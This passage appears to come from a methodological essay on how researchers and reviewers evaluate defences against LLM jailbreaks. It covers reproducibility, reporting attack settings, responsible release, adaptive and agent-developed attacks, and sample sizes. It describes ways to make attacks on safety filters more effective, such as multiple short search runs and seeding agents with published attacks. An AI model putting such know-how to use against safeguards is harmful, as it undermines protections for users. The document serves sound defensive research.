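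Publishing code does not guarantee that it runs. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, examined 104 papers on using language models to confirm software vulnerabilities, of which 59 still had publicly accessible material. Chen tried 18, and 10 worked as described. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) cites a larger study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 papers on AI in security. They got 46% of the released material to run, and 20% of the code they tested reproduced the published results. Asking a colleague to install everything on a clean machine would probably catch many of these failures.

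Authors should also publish the result of every attack on every input, which would have settled whether the invented filter helped. They should report the query limit, the stopping rule, the number of fresh starts, and how they chose these settings. For each failed attack, they should describe the idea, the effort put into it, and how the score changed over time, so that the next attacker can continue any attack whose score was still rising when it stopped.

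Publishing working jailbreaks requires more care. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable attacks. This makes comparisons easier but, as the paper acknowledges, could also make misuse easier. Authors can publish which goals each attack succeeded on and share the dangerous prompts only with reviewers and other researchers who need them.

People who break a defence have similar duties. Before submitting *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. They then released the code for every attack. A public ranking that accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders, such as *RobustBench* (2020), can allow this checking to continue after publication.

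### What a reviewer can fairly ask for

Many useful requests need little or no new work. In the invented paper, the result for the undefended model was already available and could have gone in the abstract. The paper could also state the threat model, model version, number of tries and attack settings. The threat model deserves particular attention because, according to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Arp and colleagues found an unsuitable one in 60% of the 30 security papers they reviewed.

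Public attacks make a good first test. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests input defences with prompts already in circulation and assumes the attacker doesn't know which defence is running. If a defence fails this test, it has a serious problem that its developers can fix before they build a more elaborate attack. If it passes, they still need to test it with an adaptive attack.

If a team claims that attacks succeed only 1% of the time, running an adaptive attack on 30 goals is enough to expose a large error. If the true rate were 1%, three or more attacks would succeed in only about one such test in 300. Against the invented filter, the search would need about 1,200 queries and would probably succeed on 16 or 17 of the 30 goals. A small test is much less useful when every attack fails, because the attack's true success rate could still be almost 10%.

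The authors should also spend a day or two attacking the defence by hand. For an automated search, several short runs may work better than one long run with the same total number of queries. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and its results varied a lot between runs.

Reviewers can also ask for an attack developed by an AI agent, if the authors have the computing power to run it. They should ask which attacks the agent started with. On a task where lower scores are better, Panfilov and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 when it started with 33 published attacks and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. The development runs can be much smaller than the final test. For the attack on OpenAI's safeguard model, each run used one harmful request and 1/300 of the computation allowed in the final test.

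A reviewer can't reasonably expect a small university group to hire professional red-teamers, test every commercial model or prove that no attack exists. The reviewer also can't fairly reject the invented filter just because the adaptive search got past it, if its authors claim only that it stops copied prompts and slows one kind of search. When authors lack the resources for a test, the reviewer can ask them to remove the claim that depends on it.
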